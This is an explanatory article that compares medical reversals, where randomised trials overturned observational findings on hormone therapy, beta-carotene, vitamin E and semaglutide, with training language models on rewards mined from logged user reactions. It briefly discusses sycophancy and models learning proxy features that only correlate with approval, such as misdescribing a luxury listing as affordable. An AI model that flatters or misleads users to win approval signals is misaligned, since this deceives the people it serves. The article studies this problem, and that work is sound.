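# What medical reversals teach about trusting reward signals mined from observational data

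## What do a reversed treatment and a reward learned from logs have in common?

Doctors have often adopted treatments because patients who took them did better than patients who did not, then dropped them when an experiment showed that they had no benefit or were harmful. Researchers call this a medical reversal. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now reason in a similar way. They log how people react to a model's answers (who pressed the thumbs-up, copied the text, or came back the next day) and train the next model to produce more of whatever drew good reactions. In both fields, people have noticed that something occurs alongside a good result and want to know whether more of it would produce more of that result.

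Observational data are records of what happened when nobody assigned the treatment at random. For example, a patient asked for a drug, or her doctor thought it would suit her, and a database recorded the outcome. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Software companies call this kind of experiment an A/B test. They give a random share of users version B of a product and the rest version A, then compare what the two groups do.

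*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, which lists 396 medical reversals, defines a reversal as a practice that randomised trials have found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. The reviewers counted only practices in regular use outside trials, so a new drug that fails its first test does not qualify. Doctors take up some practices because the biology sounds right, so not every reversal began with observational data.

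### A useless drug that seems to halve deaths

Suppose a drug has no effect. Health-conscious people are more likely to take it, so they make up 800 of the 1,000 users in a study but only 200 of the 1,000 non-users. They also exercise more and see a doctor sooner. During the study, 5% of them die, compared with 15% of the other participants.

| | Health-conscious | Not health-conscious | All deaths |
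|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users | 40 of 800 die | 30 of 200 die | 70 (7%) |
| 1,000 non-users | 10 of 200 die | 120 of 800 die | 130 (13%) |

The risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Here it is 7 divided by 13, or 0.54, so a newspaper would report that the drug cuts deaths by almost half.

A common cause produces the risk ratio of 0.54. Being health-conscious makes people more likely to take the drug and, separately, less likely to die, so taking the drug and surviving are correlated even though neither affects the other. Statisticians call this confounding, and the common cause a confounder. A bigger study would not remove it. With a million people in each group and the same proportions, the risk ratio would still be 0.54, with a tiny margin of error.

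An analyst who knows which people are health-conscious can compare like with like. Among health-conscious people, 5% of both users and non-users die, and among the rest, 15% of both die, so the risk ratio is 1 in each comparison. This works only for traits that were recorded accurately. Randomisation also balances unrecorded traits, apart from chance differences, which shrink as the trial grows. If we assign each of the 2,000 people to a group by coin toss, each group will have about 500 health-conscious people and 500 others. In each group, about 25 of the health-conscious people and 75 of the others will die, so the death rate will be about 10% in both.

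Many medical studies report a hazard ratio instead of a risk ratio. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment among people who have not yet had it, and the hazard ratio is the treated group's hazard divided by the untreated group's. It reflects when people die as well as how many. If a study runs until everyone has died, the risk ratio is 1 whatever the drug did, but a drug that postpones death can still show a hazard ratio below 1. For fairly rare events, the two ratios are close. If the deaths in the table occurred at a steady rate within each group, the hazard ratio would be 0.52, which would be just as wrong as the risk ratio because confounding distorts both.

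### How a language model learns from preferences

A reward model scores responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to train a language model with one. Developers first teach the language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

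An early and influential case is InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model to predict which of two outputs a contractor would prefer.

The mathematics comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and says that

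P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. To fit the scores, developers take each recorded comparison and compute a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

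loss = −log σ(r(prompt, chosen response) − r(prompt, rejected response)).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model in small steps until the average loss over all the pairs stops falling. Lambert points out that only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every response changes no prediction. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice, so anything that helps predict which response people picked will lower the loss, whether or not it is what they liked.

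The last step turns the score into a target. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, gives the standard objective, which is to make the following as large as possible on average:

r(prompt, response) − β × KL(new model, reference model).

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's choice of responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the same model before this step, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them by several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, adjusts the language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses,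 but the model still learns whatever the pairs contain.

### Which reactions developers log

A reward learned from logs is a reward model, or a direct training signal, that developers derive from users' recorded behaviour. Logs are plentiful and come from the people who use the product, whereas contractors' rankings are expensive and come from other people.

Some of the behaviour in the logs consists of users deliberately rating responses. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart emoji that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages, though only about 0.1% of messages get one. They built a dataset of a million examples from production traffic, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the probability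 that a response would receive a heart. Each response is labelled 1 if a user left a heart and 0 if not, rather than being paired with another response. They say the method could also use other signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the following day.

Other signals are by-products of use. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study clicks, copies, likes, shares and skips. They distinguish the act of copying an answer, which the company sees, from the user's preference, which it does not. A person may read a useful answer, be satisfied and copy nothing. Loghmani works with readers' votes on answers at the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and with clicks on news headlines. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026),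 data on mouse movements made reward models markedly better at predicting which response a person preferred.

The user's next message can also serve as a training signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses it without a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a bare yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recomputes how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer. Training then moves each word's probability in the same direction the complaint did. The researchers ran the method on 14,000 logged conversations.

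In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor checks the results with A/B tests that measure, among other things, how often the model's edits stay in the user's code and how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

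### The correspondence

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, formalize the link to medicine by treating the texts a person sees as treatments and the preference the person records as the outcome. Because a model has to apply what it learns to new texts, the useful unit of treatment is a feature of the response, such as its length, tone or accuracy.

| In medicine | In a reward learned from logs |
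|---|---|
| The treatment | A feature of the response |
| The patient | A user with a particular prompt |
| The measured outcome, such as a blood test | The logged reaction |
| The clinical outcome, such as survival | The user's real benefit |
| A confounder, such as being health-conscious | The user's purpose, the topic, the time of day |
| A randomised trial | Random assignment of responses to users |

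Suppose that a cheerful sign-off, like the useless drug, has no effect on anyone. Users leave a heart on 15% of answers in casual chats and 5% of answers in office work, with or without a sign-off. Of 1,000 answers with a sign-off, 800 are in casual chats and 200 are in office work. For 1,000 answers without one, the split is reversed. Hearts then appear on 13% of the answers with a sign-off and 7% of those without, so the sign-off appears to nearly double users' approval.

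A reward model has one advantage over a naive reader of the table, because its input includes the prompt. Han and colleagues' model takes in up to ten turns of the conversation, so it could in principle learn that casual chats attract hearts whatever the answer says. This amounts to the analyst's comparison of like with like, and it has the same limit, because the text may not reveal a user's mood or habit of tapping hearts.

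Loghmani gives a commercial example, a language model that writes listing titles for Airbnb. Past listings with "affordable" in the title may have drawn more bookings, but the word tends to appear in titles for cheap places, which draw more bookings anyway. A model that learned from these listings might advertise a luxury riverside property as affordable.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three standard conditions that together are sufficient for reading a record of this kind as cause and effect. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make about exactly those texts. Unconfoundedness means that what people would prefer is unrelated to which texts they happened to see. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses had some chance of appearing. In their example of a breach of unconfoundedness, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers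 full of jargon and happen to like jargon. Pooling their choices with everyone else's makes jargon look better than a layman would find it.

### Why paid comparisons are closer to an experiment

The older method, in which contractors compare two responses, looks fairly good by these standards. The same contractor judges both responses to the same prompt, so a generous judge or an easy topic raises both scores, and anything that adds equally to both cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge doesn't choose the responses, since a model generates them with some randomness in the wording. The contractor is also paid to judge every pair, so the data aren't limited to cases where someone felt like reacting. A model also writes the responses in a log of hearts, but there is no second response to the same prompt for comparison, and users react only when they feel like it.

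It is still not a proper trial, because whole responses are randomized and their features tend to occur together. Complete answers tend to be long, so a preference for completeness is hard to tell from a preference for length, much as a drug's effect is hard to tell from a vitamin's in a trial where every patient on the drug also got the vitamin. Contractors may also choose some of what they judge. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that the contractors who rate ChatGPT's responses to real users' prompts pick their tasks from a dashboard. If those who like medical questions pick medical questions, this brings back a little of the experts-and-jargon problem.

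Many comparisons are collected in a way that falls between the two. A user types a question, the chatbot offers two answers and the user picks one. The answers are paired, but the user wrote the prompt, and her purpose in asking affects both the answers she gets and the one she prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this opportunistic collection and contrast it with the gold standard, in which researchers allocate prompts and responses at random across a representative population.

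Paid comparisons fall short in representing users' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Han and colleagues used heart reactions from users for this reason, since expert annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. Medical trials draw the same complaint when the volunteers are younger or healthier than the patients who will eventually take the drug.

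A developer can randomize real users with an A/B test. Han and colleagues did this with three versions of their model, each of which handled at least a million prompts. Random assignment removes confounding from the comparison between versions. But the outcome they counted was still users' heart reactions, which belong in the table's row for blood tests, not the one for survival.

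## What happened in the best-documented reversals?

Real cases are harder to interpret than the imaginary drug that seemed to halve deaths, which had a single confounder that any reader could see in the table. In each of the four cases below, observational data suggested a benefit of a third or more, and large randomised trials then found none. Two of the treatments appeared to do harm. The reasons for the disagreement differ from case to case, and researchers are still arguing about them for hormone therapy.

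### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Menopausal hormone therapy replaces the estrogen that a woman's ovaries stop making. Women who still have a uterus usually take a progestin as well, because estrogen alone raises the risk of cancer in the uterine lining. The therapy relieves hot flushes, and for years doctors also prescribed it hoping to protect the heart. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. A 1998 pooled analysis of the observational studies found a relative risk of coronary heart disease of 0.66 for women taking estrogen with a progestin.

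Some of the best-known evidence on hormone therapy and heart disease came from the Nurses' Health Study, which began in 1976 with a questionnaire completed by 121,700 American nurses. Every two years they reported their hormone use, weight, smoking and illnesses. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (2000), Grodstein, Manson and colleagues followed 70,533 of them after menopause for up to 20 years and counted 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. After adjusting only for age, women currently on hormones had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never taken them. The users were also leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for those and other risk factors moved the figure to 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.71, which reflects uncertainty from chance but not from confounding. Adjusting for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise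 as well raised it only to 0.64. Because so many recorded differences mattered so little, it was easy to conclude that unrecorded ones could hardly account for the rest.

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) tested the idea in a randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. The investigators gave 8,506 of them a daily tablet of estrogen and progestin and the rest a placebo. They planned to continue for 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2, when breast cancers passed a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports a hazard ratio for coronary heart disease of 1.29. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports 1.24, using a few more months of data and centrally checked diagnoses.

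The rate was 39 cases per 10,000 women a year on hormones, against 33 on placebo. The added risk to any one woman was small, and after adjusting for the repeated looks at the data, the interval (0.97 to 1.60) includes no added risk, though even its lower end is well above 0.61. Prescriptions for hormones fell sharply after the results came out.

### Counting from the first tablet

The relative risk of coronary disease was highest in the trial's first year, when 42 women on hormones and 23 on placebo developed it, a hazard ratio of 1.81. The yearly ratio was between 1.25 and 1.45 over the next four years, and 0.70 from the sixth year on.

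The trial followed every woman from her first tablet, but the nurses' study mostly missed the period just after women started hormones. By the study's own rough estimate, less than 8% of current users' follow-up time fell within their first year of use. The study also classified each woman's hormone use for two years at a time, based on the questionnaire at the start of that period. A nurse who started hormones after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next would therefore have counted as a non-user.

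An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10,000 women start a drug and 10,000 don't, and 200 in each group will have a heart attack within six years. The drug doesn't change that total but brings some attacks forward. Among the users, 120 attacks happen in the first year and 80 in the next five, while among the others 40 happen in the first year and 160 later. If a study enrols only women without heart disease at the end of year one, it will find 80 attacks among the users and 160 among the others, and the drug will appear to halve the risk. Epidemiologists call this prevalent user bias, and *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the nurses' study.

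Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, including Grodstein and Manson, reanalyzed the same nurses' records in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). They treated the records as a sequence of small trials. At each questionnaire, they identified the women who were eligible to start combined therapy and followed those who started it and those who did not as separate groups. In the main analysis, a woman stayed in her original group even if she later stopped or started treatment, to match the trial's approach. This is an early and influential example of target trial emulation, in which researchers design an observational analysis to copy the protocol of a particular trial.

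| Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease | Nurses, reanalysed | WHI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Early period | 1.42 (first two years) | 1.81 (first year) |
| Within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Longer after menopause | 1.12 | 1.22 (10–19 years), 1.71 (20 or more) |

The apparent protection had disappeared. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the gap between the two studies. But their confidence intervals are wide. The interval around the 1.42 estimate runs from 0.92 to 2.20, so that estimate is only weak evidence of early harm. Hansford and colleagues write that the reanalysis found an increased risk similar to the trial's. That description fits the first two years but not the whole follow-up.

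A second set of data supports the same conclusion. Alongside its trial, the WHI followed a large group of women who had decided for themselves whether to take hormones. In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues found that the hazard ratios in this group were 39% to 48% lower than in the trial after adjustment for age. Most of the difference disappeared once they also accounted for confounders and for how long each woman had been on treatment. This analysis kept the long-term users but separated them from women who had just started.

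Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2015), in *Point*, accept that the late start explains the contradiction, but say it remains unclear why the risk among long-term users fell below that of non-users. The early loss of vulnerable women may be only part of the reason. Healthy-user bias may also contribute, since women who keep taking a preventive drug for ten years are unlikely to be typical.

### The same nurses, and the right answer about stroke

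The randomised WHI trial did confirm one finding from the nurses' study, that estrogen plus progestin was associated with a higher risk of stroke. In the same 2000 paper, Grodstein and colleagues reported that women on the combination had 1.45 times the stroke risk of women who had never taken hormones (interval 1.10 to 1.92). Two years later, the trial found a hazard ratio of 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85).

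Vandenbroucke and Pearce point out that observational studies of current users also agreed with the trials on blood clots, breast cancer and colon cancer. They attribute this to effects that did not reverse over time. Breast cancer risk rose slowly with years of use, and clot risk peaked early but stayed high. A study that misses the first year of use will still get the direction of such effects right. The likely confounding also worked against the stroke finding, because lean non-smokers should have had fewer strokes.

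The two figures may have matched so closely partly by luck. After all their adjustments, Prentice and colleagues still found that stroke results in the WHI's own observational group differed somewhat from the trial's. Even so, the same team, using the same set of questionnaires, got a good answer about strokes and a bad one about heart attacks. Nobody could have graded the data as a whole as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and the same is probably true of a company's logs.

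### Were the hormone studies wrong, or did they answer another question?

Defenders of hormone therapy say the WHI tested it on the wrong women. Participants were 63 on average, whereas women who take hormones for hot flushes usually start around menopause, at about 50. If estrogen protects healthy arteries and endangers diseased ones, a trial in older women would miss the benefit. The lower half of the table above fits this idea, and so does a separate WHI trial of estrogen alone in women with a prior hysterectomy. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports no overall protection, but a hazard ratio of 0.63 among women in their fifties.

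The evidence for that is thin. The interval around 0.63 runs from 0.36 to 1.08. In the combined trial, the 0.89 for recent menopause comes from 31 cases on hormones and 34 on placebo, and the trend with time since menopause was not statistically significant. Manson and colleagues ran about 36 subgroup tests, enough to produce one or two striking results by chance, and they advised doctors not to choose patients on this basis.

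The dispute now affects policy. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would remove the prominent warning about heart attack, stroke and dementia from more than 20 hormone products. It cited figures of 25% to 50% less cardiovascular disease among women who start hormones early (Urology Times, 2025). Manson, whose research had contributed to the original warning, welcomed the change but told the Associated Press that the evidence for broad health benefits was not "as conclusive or definitive" as the FDA's commissioner had claimed (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reported on a long-term study in which women aged 45 to 59 on hormones had no more heart attacks, strokes, clots or deaths.

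That is reassuring for a woman of 50 with hot flushes, but it doesn't show that the treatment protects her. The FDA cited a benefit about as large as the one observational studies reported in the 1990s, but no trial has established it, even in younger women.

The original analysis may have fairly accurately described women who had already been on hormones for some time. Doctors used it to advise women on whether to start hormones, which is a different question, and the advice was wrong for the women in the trial. It was probably too optimistic for younger women as well, since the reanalysis estimate for those near menopause is 0.84, with an interval that includes no effect. A developer who learns only from people still using a chatbot has a similar problem, because anyone the product drove away in the first week is missing from the data.

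### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

The observational studies and the trials of beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots that the body converts into vitamin A, differed in the treatment. The early evidence was about food. A study published in 1981, which had followed 1,954 male employees of the Western Electric Company in Chicago for 19 years, found seven times as much lung cancer among men in the lowest quarter for carotene intake as among men in the highest. Only 33 of the men developed the disease, so the figure was very uncertain, but other studies of diet and of blood levels also linked more beta-carotene with less cancer. A protective effect was also biologically plausible, because beta-carotene is an antioxidant and can neutralise some molecules that damage DNA.

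Two large trials tested beta-carotene pills. The ATBC trial (Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention), published in 1994, randomly assigned 29,133 male smokers in Finland to take 20 mg of beta-carotene a day, vitamin E, both or neither. After five to eight years, the men taking beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer than the men not taking it (confidence interval 3% to 36%) and 8% more deaths from all causes. In the United States, CARET (the Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial) gave 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers either a placebo or 30 mg of beta-carotene a day with a form of vitamin A. Its investigators stopped the treatment 21 months early. Lung cancer was 28% more common in the treated group (confidence interval 4% to 57%), and deaths from all causes were 17% more common.

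Before the Finnish trial began, the researchers measured the beta-carotene in each man's blood. Men in the top fifth later had about 20% less lung cancer than men in the bottom fifth, as the observational studies would have predicted. But when the researchers raised beta-carotene levels with a pill, lung cancer became more common. The obvious reading is that beta-carotene in the blood was largely a marker for something else, such as eating a lot of fruit and vegetables or smoking less heavily.

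Confounding can explain why there was no benefit, but the dose is a more likely explanation for the harm. The Finnish pills raised the men's blood levels of beta-carotene to more than ten times what their diets had produced. In later laboratory work, ferrets that breathed cigarette smoke while on high doses developed precancerous changes in their lungs. Smoking seems to matter in people too. The Physicians' Health Study gave beta-carotene or a placebo to 22,071 American doctors, few of whom smoked, and found that beta-carotene neither raised nor lowered cancer rates over 12 years.

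The trials tested whether large amounts of beta-carotene, on its own, would protect smokers from cancer as vegetables appeared to. They did not test whether smokers who eat more carrots get less cancer, so that remains possible. Someone who trains a language model on logged reactions takes a similar step by picking out a feature that accompanied good answers and producing more of it than the logs contained.

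### Vitamin E and heart disease

That defence is weaker for vitamin E, because many of the people in the observational studies were already taking it as a pill. In 1993 the Nurses' Health Study, the source of the hormone findings, reported on 87,245 women followed for up to eight years. After adjustment for age and smoking, the fifth of women with the highest vitamin E intake had 0.66 times the coronary risk of the fifth with the lowest. In a companion study of 39,910 male health professionals, the ratio was 0.60. In both studies, the lower risk appeared mainly among people who had taken supplements for at least two years.

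A small British trial, the Cambridge Heart Antioxidant Study (CHAOS), seemed to confirm that vitamin E protects the heart. It gave 2,002 heart patients vitamin E or a placebo, and in 1996 it reported 77% fewer non-fatal heart attacks on the vitamin. Larger trials did not confirm the benefit. In the Heart Outcomes Prevention Evaluation (HOPE), 9,541 people at high risk took 400 units of vitamin E a day or a placebo for four and a half years. The relative risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes on vitamin E, compared with placebo, was 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16).

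In 2005, the Women's Health Study largely answered the objection that HOPE's patients, most of whom already had diseased arteries, had started vitamin E too late. Its 39,876 participants were healthy American women aged 45 or over, many of them nurses, so they resembled the women in the original research. They took 600 units of vitamin E or a placebo every other day for ten years. The relative risk was 1.01 for heart attacks (0.82 to 1.23) and 0.93 for major cardiovascular events as a whole (0.82 to 1.05). Cardiovascular deaths were 24% lower on vitamin E, which left some hope of a benefit until 2008, when a trial in 14,641 male doctors found no such reduction.

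Of the four cases, this one had the trials that most closely matched the observational studies, with a similar population, supplement and purpose. Confounding is therefore the natural explanation, since people who take vitamins for years tend to look after themselves in other ways too. *Results of Observational Studies* lists antioxidants and cancer, along with hormones and heart disease, among the high-profile contradictions that led some researchers to argue that observational results should only suggest hypotheses, to be tested in a trial before clinical practice changes.

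### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Semaglutide, widely known as Ozempic, is a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. Doctors had not adopted it as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, so the case is not strictly a medical reversal. It is worth including because it is recent and the observational research used a modern design meant to avoid the mistake in the hormone studies.

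In 2024 William Wang and colleagues published a target trial emulation based on US health records. They compared people with type 2 diabetes starting semaglutide with similar people starting other diabetes drugs, and followed them for up to three years from the first prescription. The hazard ratio for a first diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease was 0.33 compared with insulin, or about two-thirds lower, and 0.59 compared with older drugs in semaglutide's class.

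Counting from the first prescription does not address confounding, and the records contained a warning sign of it. In a letter to the journal, *Falsification periods seen with an immediate reduction in Alzheimer's disease with semaglutide*, Widera (2025) pointed out that the curves for the two groups separated within 30 days, perhaps before some patients had taken a dose. Alzheimer's disease develops over years, and no known mechanism would let a drug prevent it in days. Widera thought it more plausible that the groups had differed from the start, possibly in ways that led doctors to prescribe one drug rather than the other. For example, doctors often prescribe insulin to people whose diabetes is more advanced.

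Two randomised trials, evoke and evoke+, had begun enrolling in 2021, before Wang's paper, based on earlier records and animal studies. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)*, published in March 2026, reports the results for 3,808 people aged 55 to 85 who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and whose tests had confirmed Alzheimer's disease. Half took semaglutide tablets and half took a placebo. The main measure was an 18-point scale on which clinicians rate memory and everyday functioning, where higher scores mean worse impairment. After two years, patients in evoke had worsened by 2.3 points on both semaglutide and placebo. In evoke+ they had worsened by 2.2 points on semaglutide and 2.1 on placebo. The confidence intervals exclude a benefit of more than about a third of a point. Some markers of the disease in spinal fluid improved on semaglutide, but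 the patients taking it did no better than those on placebo.

Wang and colleagues used health records to count first diagnoses of Alzheimer's among people with diabetes, while the evoke trials tested the drug in people who already had Alzheimer's, with or without diabetes. A drug might prevent a disease but not help people who already have it. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer’s disease* describes the result as a broader test of whether agreement between observational and biological evidence is enough to expect a drug to work in people with symptoms. It wasn't enough here, but the drug might still prevent the disease.

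It even has some support from randomised trials. *Beyond lecanemab* describes an analysis of three placebo-controlled heart trials, with 15,820 diabetic patients, in which those assigned to drugs of this class developed dementia less often. *Recent advances in incretin-based therapy for the treatment of cognitive impairment* reports another trial, of the related drug dulaglutide, in which 4.05 per 100 patients a year developed cognitive impairment, compared with 4.35 on placebo. Those raw rates differ by only 7%. The researchers calculated a 14% reduction using an adjustment they chose after the trial had ended. Impairment on a cognitive test is also a broader outcome than Alzheimer's disease, and none of these trials was designed primarily to study dementia.

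Evoke may also have failed because too little semaglutide reaches the brain. According to *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties*, the drug's concentration in spinal fluid is less than 0.1% of that in the blood, so related drugs that enter the brain more easily might do better. If that is why evoke failed, the low concentration also counts against semaglutide for prevention, unless the drug protects the brain indirectly, for example by improving blood sugar or blood vessels.

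A trial in people at high risk who have no symptoms yet would settle the question. It might find a modest benefit, but a two-thirds reduction is hard to believe. The best reason for doubt is the gap that opened in the first month, which was visible in the health records before evoke reported any results.

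## How often do trials overturn observational findings, and what predicts it?

The findings on hormones, vitamins and semaglutide are well known because trials contradicted them, so they are no guide to how often that happens. Two catalogues of reversals look more promising. The larger, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, covers 7,036 articles published between 2003 and 2017, of which 3,017 reported a randomised trial of a medical practice. Of those trials, 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested established ones. In 1,229 of the trials of established practices, the practice worked or the result was unclear. The reviewers dropped 19 of the remaining 415 because a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, had reached a different conclusion. That left 396 reversals, which is 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested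 an established practice.

Neither figure measures how often observational evidence fails. Few funders will pay for a trial of a practice that nobody doubts, so the tested practices were probably shakier than the rest. Many were also based on something other than observational data. Compression stockings became popular after a trial published in 2000, and stroke guidelines recommended them although few trials had included stroke patients. The argument for automated chest-compression machines was that paramedics tire and press less deeply. Bypass surgery on a beating heart is a better example of a trial going against observational findings. It came back into favour after observational studies in the 1990s linked it with better early results than the usual operation, in which surgeons stop the heart and a machine circulates the blood. In a trial of 2,203 patients, those who had the beating-heart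 operation were 28% more likely to die within five years.

For the other catalogue, published in 2005, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis followed up 45 famous clinical studies that had each reported an effective treatment and collected more than 1,000 citations. Six were not randomised, and for five of those, later research contradicted the result or found a weaker effect. The same happened to nine of the 39 randomised trials. Six studies are a very small sample, and they include the nurses' results on hormones and vitamin E. Studies also often become famous because their results are surprisingly large, and such results are the most likely to shrink in later research.

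### Pairs of studies on the same question

To estimate how often trials overturn observational findings, researchers need questions that both kinds of study have addressed, chosen without regard to whether the answers agree. They then divide one relative effect by the other to get a ratio of ratios. If trials find a risk ratio for death of 0.90 and observational studies find 0.75, dividing the trial result by the observational one gives 1.20. A ratio above 1 here means the treatment looked better in the observational studies than in the trials. Some teams divide the other way round, which would turn this 1.20 into 0.83.

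Bröckelmann, Balduzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence*, compared 129 pairs of pooled results from systematic reviews in leading medical journals. Each pair had one result from trials and one from cohort studies, which follow people over time and compare those who had a treatment or habit with those who did not. For each pair, the team divided the trial result by the cohort result.

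Two nutrition studies used the same direction. Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, also compared pooled results. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, paired each trial with the cohort study whose participants, diet and outcome were most like the trial's.

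In *Systematic differences in effect estimates between observational studies and randomized control trials*, Kimachi, Onishi and colleagues (2021) divided the observational result for kidney disease treatments by the trial result and got 1.05. This ratio covers only yes-or-no outcomes, such as death. The table shows its inverse to match the other figures.

| Field | Pairs | Trial result ÷ observational result (95% confidence interval) | Prediction interval |
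|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 120 | 1.04 (0.97 to 1.11) | 0.63 to 1.71 |
| Nutrition, pooled results | 66 | 1.04 (0.99 to 1.10) | 0.77 to 1.41 |
| Nutrition, single studies | 54 | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | 0.64 to 1.56 |
| Kidney disease | 56 | 0.95 (0.81 to 1.11) | not given |

Every confidence interval includes 1, so they give no clear sign that observational studies make treatments look better or worse overall. However, the pairs are not a random sample of medical questions. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, which covers 346 questions about drugs, notes that reviewers tend to pool the two kinds of study when evidence is limited. If they had plenty of trials, they would use only those.

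### How an average near 1 hides large errors

Suppose observational studies made half of all treatments look twice as good as they are, and the rest half as good. The ratios would average out to 1, even though every study was badly wrong.

The prediction intervals in the table show how widely the individual ratios vary. For general medicine, the interval is 0.63 to 1.71. If cohort studies find that a treatment cuts deaths by 30% (a risk ratio of 0.70), trials of it could plausibly find a risk ratio anywhere from 0.44 to 1.20, which is a range from a 56% cut in deaths to a 20% increase.

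The share of pairs that disagree depends on what counts as disagreement. In the one-to-one nutrition comparison, the trial and the cohort study differed by more than chance would readily explain in 9 of 54 pairs. That test is lenient, because imprecise results can be far apart and still pass. The results pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs, though many were so close to no effect that direction means little. In their 2024 comparison, Stadelmaier and colleagues also applied a strict test. To pass, both results had to be statistically significant in the same direction, or both had to rule out an effect large enough to matter. Only 15 of 79 pairs passed.

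The kidney studies give a similar range. Kimachi and colleagues found a clear difference in 8 of 56 pairs, but in 27 of the 56, one kind of study reached statistical significance and the other did not. The second count overstates the conflict, because this can happen when the estimates are identical and one set of studies is smaller. No pair had significant results in opposite directions. Roughly one in six is a fair estimate of the rate of outright contradiction in these fields, though it includes only contradictions that the studies were large enough to detect.

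The average also hides a pattern in the errors, because two groups of pairs nearly cancel out. In the 79 of Bröckelmann and colleagues' pairs where the cohort studies pointed to a benefit, the ratio was 1.18, so the trials were less favourable. In the 41 pairs where the cohort studies pointed to harm or no effect, it was 0.81, so the trials were more favourable. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because any set of results picked for looking good will include some that look good by luck, and a new study won't repeat that luck.

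For someone deciding what to adopt, 1.18 is the more useful figure, because nobody takes up a treatment that seems to do harm. Multiplying a cohort study's risk ratio of 0.70 by 1.18 gives 0.83, so on average a 30% reduction in deaths becomes 17%. A developer who searches logs for features to reward is in the same position, because they pick only the features that seem to please users.

### Pairs that compare different things

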